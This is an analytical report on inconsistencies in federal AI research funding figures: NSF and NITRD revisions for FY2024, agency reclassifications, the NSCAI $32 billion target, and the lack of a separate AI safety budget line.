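Federal documents contain three different amounts for NSF's AI funding in FY2024, and the highest is 37 percent above the lowest. The National Science and Technology Council reported $602.6 million in November 2024. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the agency's FY2026 budget request, gives $635.65 million. In May 2026, the Council raised its figure to $824.9 million.

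| NSF's AI funding (millions of dollars) | FY2024 | FY2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 supplement | 602.6 | none | none |
| NSF's budget request | 635.65 | 655.23 | +3% |
| May 2026 supplement | 824.9 | 516.7 | −37% |

The last two rows describe the same presidential request, but one shows a small increase for AI and the other a cut of more than a third. Part of the difference probably arises because NSF counts AI across all its directorates, while the council counts it only within NSF's computing research, which the President proposed to cut deeply. In NSF's count, AI funding in the computer science directorate would have fallen from $342.2 million to $284.5 million, while biology's would have risen from $20 million to $50 million and the geosciences' from about $2 million to $24 million. NSF also warns that its AI amounts may overlap with those for other topics,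 so adding them to its other figures could count some money twice.

The council's two FY2024 figures differ by $222.3 million. Core AI accounts for $149.9 million of the difference, including $30.8 million in supplemental money, and cross-cutting AI accounts for the other $72.4 million. About $58 million of the cross-cutting difference arose because NSF counted 19 percent of its other computing research as AI instead of 15 percent.

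### The revision of the FY2024 total

Other agencies' figures changed too. Between the two editions, the federal AI total for FY2024 rose 31 percent, from $2,977.5 million to $3,911.3 million. The Energy Department, NSF and NIH account for almost three-quarters of the increase.

| Agency (millions of dollars) | November 2024 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | 211.3 | 467.5 | +256.2 |
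| NSF | 602.6 | 824.9 | +222.3 |
| NIH | 1,060.2 | 1,270.1 | +209.9 |
| Defense Department, including DARPA | 714.5 | 805.6 | +91.1 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health | 50.6 | 135.6 | +85.0 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 38.6 | 86.3 | +47.7 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 10.0 | 47.0 | +37.0 |
| All others | 289.7 | 274.3 | −15.4 |
| Total | 2,977.5 | 3,911.3 | +933.8 |

The council published the new amounts without mentioning the revision. Its remark that actual funding tends to exceed requests does not explain the change, because the November 2024 figure already reflected enacted appropriations.

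Supplemental money explains only a small part of the change. The council identifies $78.3 million of it in core AI for FY2024. Even if the Defense Department and NSF had also counted as AI all the other supplemental money that the council's category amounts allow, the total would be about $155 million, or a sixth of the revision.

Reported AI funding can rise because an agency counts a larger share of its existing research as AI, as happened at NIH. The agency counted 30.5 percent of its FY2024 data research as AI in the November 2024 edition and 40.3 percent in the May 2026 edition. Between the two editions, the reported FY2024 total for data research rose by $17.8 million, while the AI portion rose by $135.5 million.

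The Energy Department also moved money between categories. Its FY2024 funding for new kinds of powerful computer fell from $525.6 million to $167.1 million, while its funding for running and using such computers rose from $417.9 million to $754.7 million. The changes nearly cancel out, which suggests that officials reclassified more than $300 million of existing work. The later edition also counts $38.1 million of the department's cybersecurity research as AI, while the earlier one counts none.

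Some agencies may have added programs they had previously left out. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which funds high-risk medical research, first reported $50.6 million for FY2024, all of it core AI. It later reported $141.9 million across four categories, counting all but $6.3 million as AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs more than quadrupled its figure, with no supplemental money to explain the increase.

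### Who decides what counts

In 2010, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside experts, reviewed the NITRD program and found that each agency chose what to report and in which category. Neither the program's coordination office nor its subcommittee checked those choices. PCAST concluded that the published total, then more than $4 billion, greatly overstated federal spending on computing research. Agencies had counted spending on computers and software that supported research in other fields, such as physics and medicine.

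NIH published enough information about its grants for PCAST to test this. An expert at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center, examined the 100 largest awards that NIH had reported as computing research for 2009. They were worth $575 million, about half of NIH's reported total. The expert read the available abstracts and judged whether each project contributed anything new to computing.

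| Contribution to computing research | Awards | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | 2% |
| Borderline | 14 | 9% |
| No | 77 | 86% |
| No abstract | 5 | 3% |

A single $250 million award accounted for much of the money in the "no" group. Without that award, more than 75 percent of the money still went to projects with no computing research. Another weakness of the sample is that the largest awards are the most likely to pay for shared facilities, so NIH's smaller grants may have contained more computing research.

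The review predates the AI category by nine years, so analysts cannot use its percentages to correct today's AI figures. The problem it identified is still relevant because NIH now reports more AI research than any other agency, and most of it is cross-cutting. A grant to study dementia with machine learning may advance AI or may only apply existing tools, and someone would have to read the grant to tell which.

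PCAST considered NSF's reporting reasonably accurate, which is reassuring for the CJS share because NSF provides most of that money. But PCAST assessed only whether NSF's programs were computing research and did not assess the percentages that NSF now uses to estimate how much of that research is AI.

Agencies also define research and development differently. The Congressional Research Service notes that NASA may include operating expenses in accounts described as research, while the Defense Department groups research with testing and evaluation. It warns that such inconsistencies limit comparisons between agencies. Analysts who calculate AI as a percentage of each agency's research budget therefore face uncertainty in both the AI figure and the budget total.

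### The case for using the series

Despite these weaknesses, the NITRD series is the most useful public starting point for measuring federal AI research. It applies common categories to 24 budget lines, and analysts who distrust the percentages can use the core AI figures alone. Because the law requires the report, the series should continue even if an administration's priorities change.

Other counts are narrower or measure something else. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* covers new federal contracts whose descriptions contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI." This method can capture purchases of AI systems, which the NITRD series leaves out, but it misses contracts for AI work that use neither term and research grants, the main way NSF and NIH support university scientists.

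The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP 2024), a technology policy think tank, instead tried to follow individual programs through agency budget requests. It complained that the government lacked "standardized, timely, and accurate reporting" of appropriations, and that continuing resolutions made program funding especially hard to track. The NITRD series partly solves the standardization problem by giving agencies common categories. It does less about timeliness, since eighteen months passed between the last two editions.

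The newest edition also contains less detail, which makes it harder to find out why a figure changed. The November 2024 edition listed AI funding separately for the Army, the Navy and individual Energy Department offices. It explained each agency's changes of more than $10 million and included a table for the National AI Research Institutes, which requested $72.3 million for FY2025. The May 2026 edition combined the military services into one line and the Energy Department's offices, apart from the nuclear security agency, into another. It gave only general reasons for the changes and referred readers to an NSF web page for the institutes.

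### The $32 billion target

The best-known use of the totals is to measure how far the government has fallen short of a spending target. In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent body created by Congress, recommended doubling nondefense AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026 (Peterson, 2021). That would take five doublings from the starting point of about $1 billion in annual civil spending reported in Research Professional News' *Academics, industry and officials say $1bn annual public funding should be $32bn*.

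That starting point is close to NITRD's first totals, for FY2020, which left out the Defense Department. For a fair comparison, the table removes defense from the later totals too. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI's path | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| AI total without the Defense Department | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 (request) |

Funding reached about a fifth of the commission's path in FY2025. The FY2026 request is only 7 percent of the target, although actual funding will probably be higher because Congress rejected the largest cuts. No plausible correction to the figures would close this gap, but changes in counting can make progress look faster than it was. Nondefense AI research in FY2024 reached 28 percent of the path according to the November 2024 figures and 39 percent according to the revised ones. Congress had passed its regular FY2024 appropriations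 before either edition appeared.

The $32 billion target was also very large compared with existing research budgets. In FY2025, all nondefense research in the NITRD series, including work unrelated to AI, came to about $8.1 billion. All federal research and development outside the Defense Department came to about $100 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the target would have been nearly a third of it. NSCAI expected part of the money to go to a proposed National Technology Foundation, for which it recommended $20 billion in FY2026.

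A bipartisan group of four senators revived the target in May 2024. In their AI roadmap, they called for at least $32 billion a year in nondefense research and proposed emergency appropriations to reach that level, according to *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024). The senators took the commission's dollar amount but would have spent some of it on broader priorities, such as carrying out the CHIPS and Science Act. Much of that spending might never have appeared in NITRD's AI total, so the government could have met the senators' goal while that total stayed below $32 billion.

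The proposal is directly relevant to the CJS bill. The senators addressed their request to the Senate Appropriations Committee (The Washington Times, 2024). Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024) lists the Commerce Department, NSF, NIST and NASA among the agencies that would have received money.

Think tanks still use the target, sometimes with mismatched figures. SCSP compared it with roughly $3 billion in federal AI research, citing NITRD data that by then included defense. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts nondefense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in FY2025 and describes this as money the government invested. That amount matches NITRD's total request for the year, which included defense. The later estimate without defense is also $3.3 billion, so the CSIS figure turned out to be about right by coincidence.

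### Trends and rankings

Analysts also use the series to judge whether federal support for AI is growing. The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, concluded that it had leveled off at around $3.3 billion a year over four years. The November 2024 edition fits that conclusion fairly well, with about $3.1 billion for FY2023, $3.0 billion for FY2024 and $3.3 billion requested for FY2025. The totals in the May 2026 edition, $3.9 billion for FY2024 and $4.2 billion for FY2025, do not fit it.

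The direction of the change from FY2023 to FY2024 depends on the edition. With supplemental money included in both years, the November 2024 figures show a 6 percent decline, from $3,206.6 million to $3,013.2 million. Using the revised FY2024 figure instead gives a 22 percent increase. The second comparison is less reliable because it compares a revised FY2024 total with an unrevised FY2023 total, and the council has not published a revised total for FY2023.

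Any long series built from several editions carries this risk. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* combined three supplements and found that federal computing and AI research grew by $2.8 billion from FY2021 to FY2025, though the FY2025 figure was a request. Comparing years within one edition avoids changes between editions, but NSF used different percentages for different years even within the May 2026 edition.

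Rankings can go wrong when analysts confuse AI research with research in general. SCSP named NASA among five organizations it called AI pioneers and said they consistently made the largest research investments. Next to this list, it cited Congressional Research Service data on total federal research, of which NASA is one of the largest funders. But the November 2024 supplement lists only $11.8 million in AI funding for NASA in FY2024, compared with $138.1 million for the Agriculture Department, which SCSP left off its list.

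### AI safety research

Analysts cannot use the NITRD totals to measure federal funding for AI safety, because the council gives no separate amount for it. It groups research on interpreting and controlling AI systems in one focus area with defenses against AI-driven cyberattacks and protection against data leaks. Even with an amount for that area, analysts would have to separate safety research from ordinary security work.

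The AI total leaves out some relevant work. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception program, for example, developed defenses against inputs designed to fool AI systems. In November 2024, the National Science and Technology Council named the program's completion as one reason DARPA's funding for both AI and data research fell. DARPA did not count any of its data research as AI, so the AI total left out part of the program. The total is therefore not even a reliable upper limit on safety funding.

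Other agencies combine safety with different goals. In the FY2025 request, the Energy Department sought $28.8 million more for a group of activities including trustworthy AI, privacy technology, AI for scientific computing and graduate fellowships. The Department of Homeland Security sought $16 million more for AI security and assurance, software assurance and data privacy combined, and reported it under cybersecurity. NSF lists the explainability and robustness of AI decisions among the subjects it supports, but it also gives no amount.

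CSIS lists interpretability among the research areas where companies have little short-term incentive to invest, which makes it a strong candidate for government support. The NITRD tables are not detailed enough to show whether the government provides that support, so analysts have to look at more detailed sources. The cap on CAISI's budget is one of the few explicit amounts, but it covers a single unit that works on evaluations and standards as well as research.

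An independent estimate would have to start with individual programs and grants. NITRD maintains a public directory of federal AI research programs, and SCSP counted more than 200 of them in 2024. Researchers could classify grant abstracts much as the 2010 review did, with separate labels for work that is mainly about safety, partly about safety, or only mentions it. They would then have to decide how much of each mixed grant to count. If they published the result as a range, with the rules for each label, readers could see how much of the total depends on those decisions.
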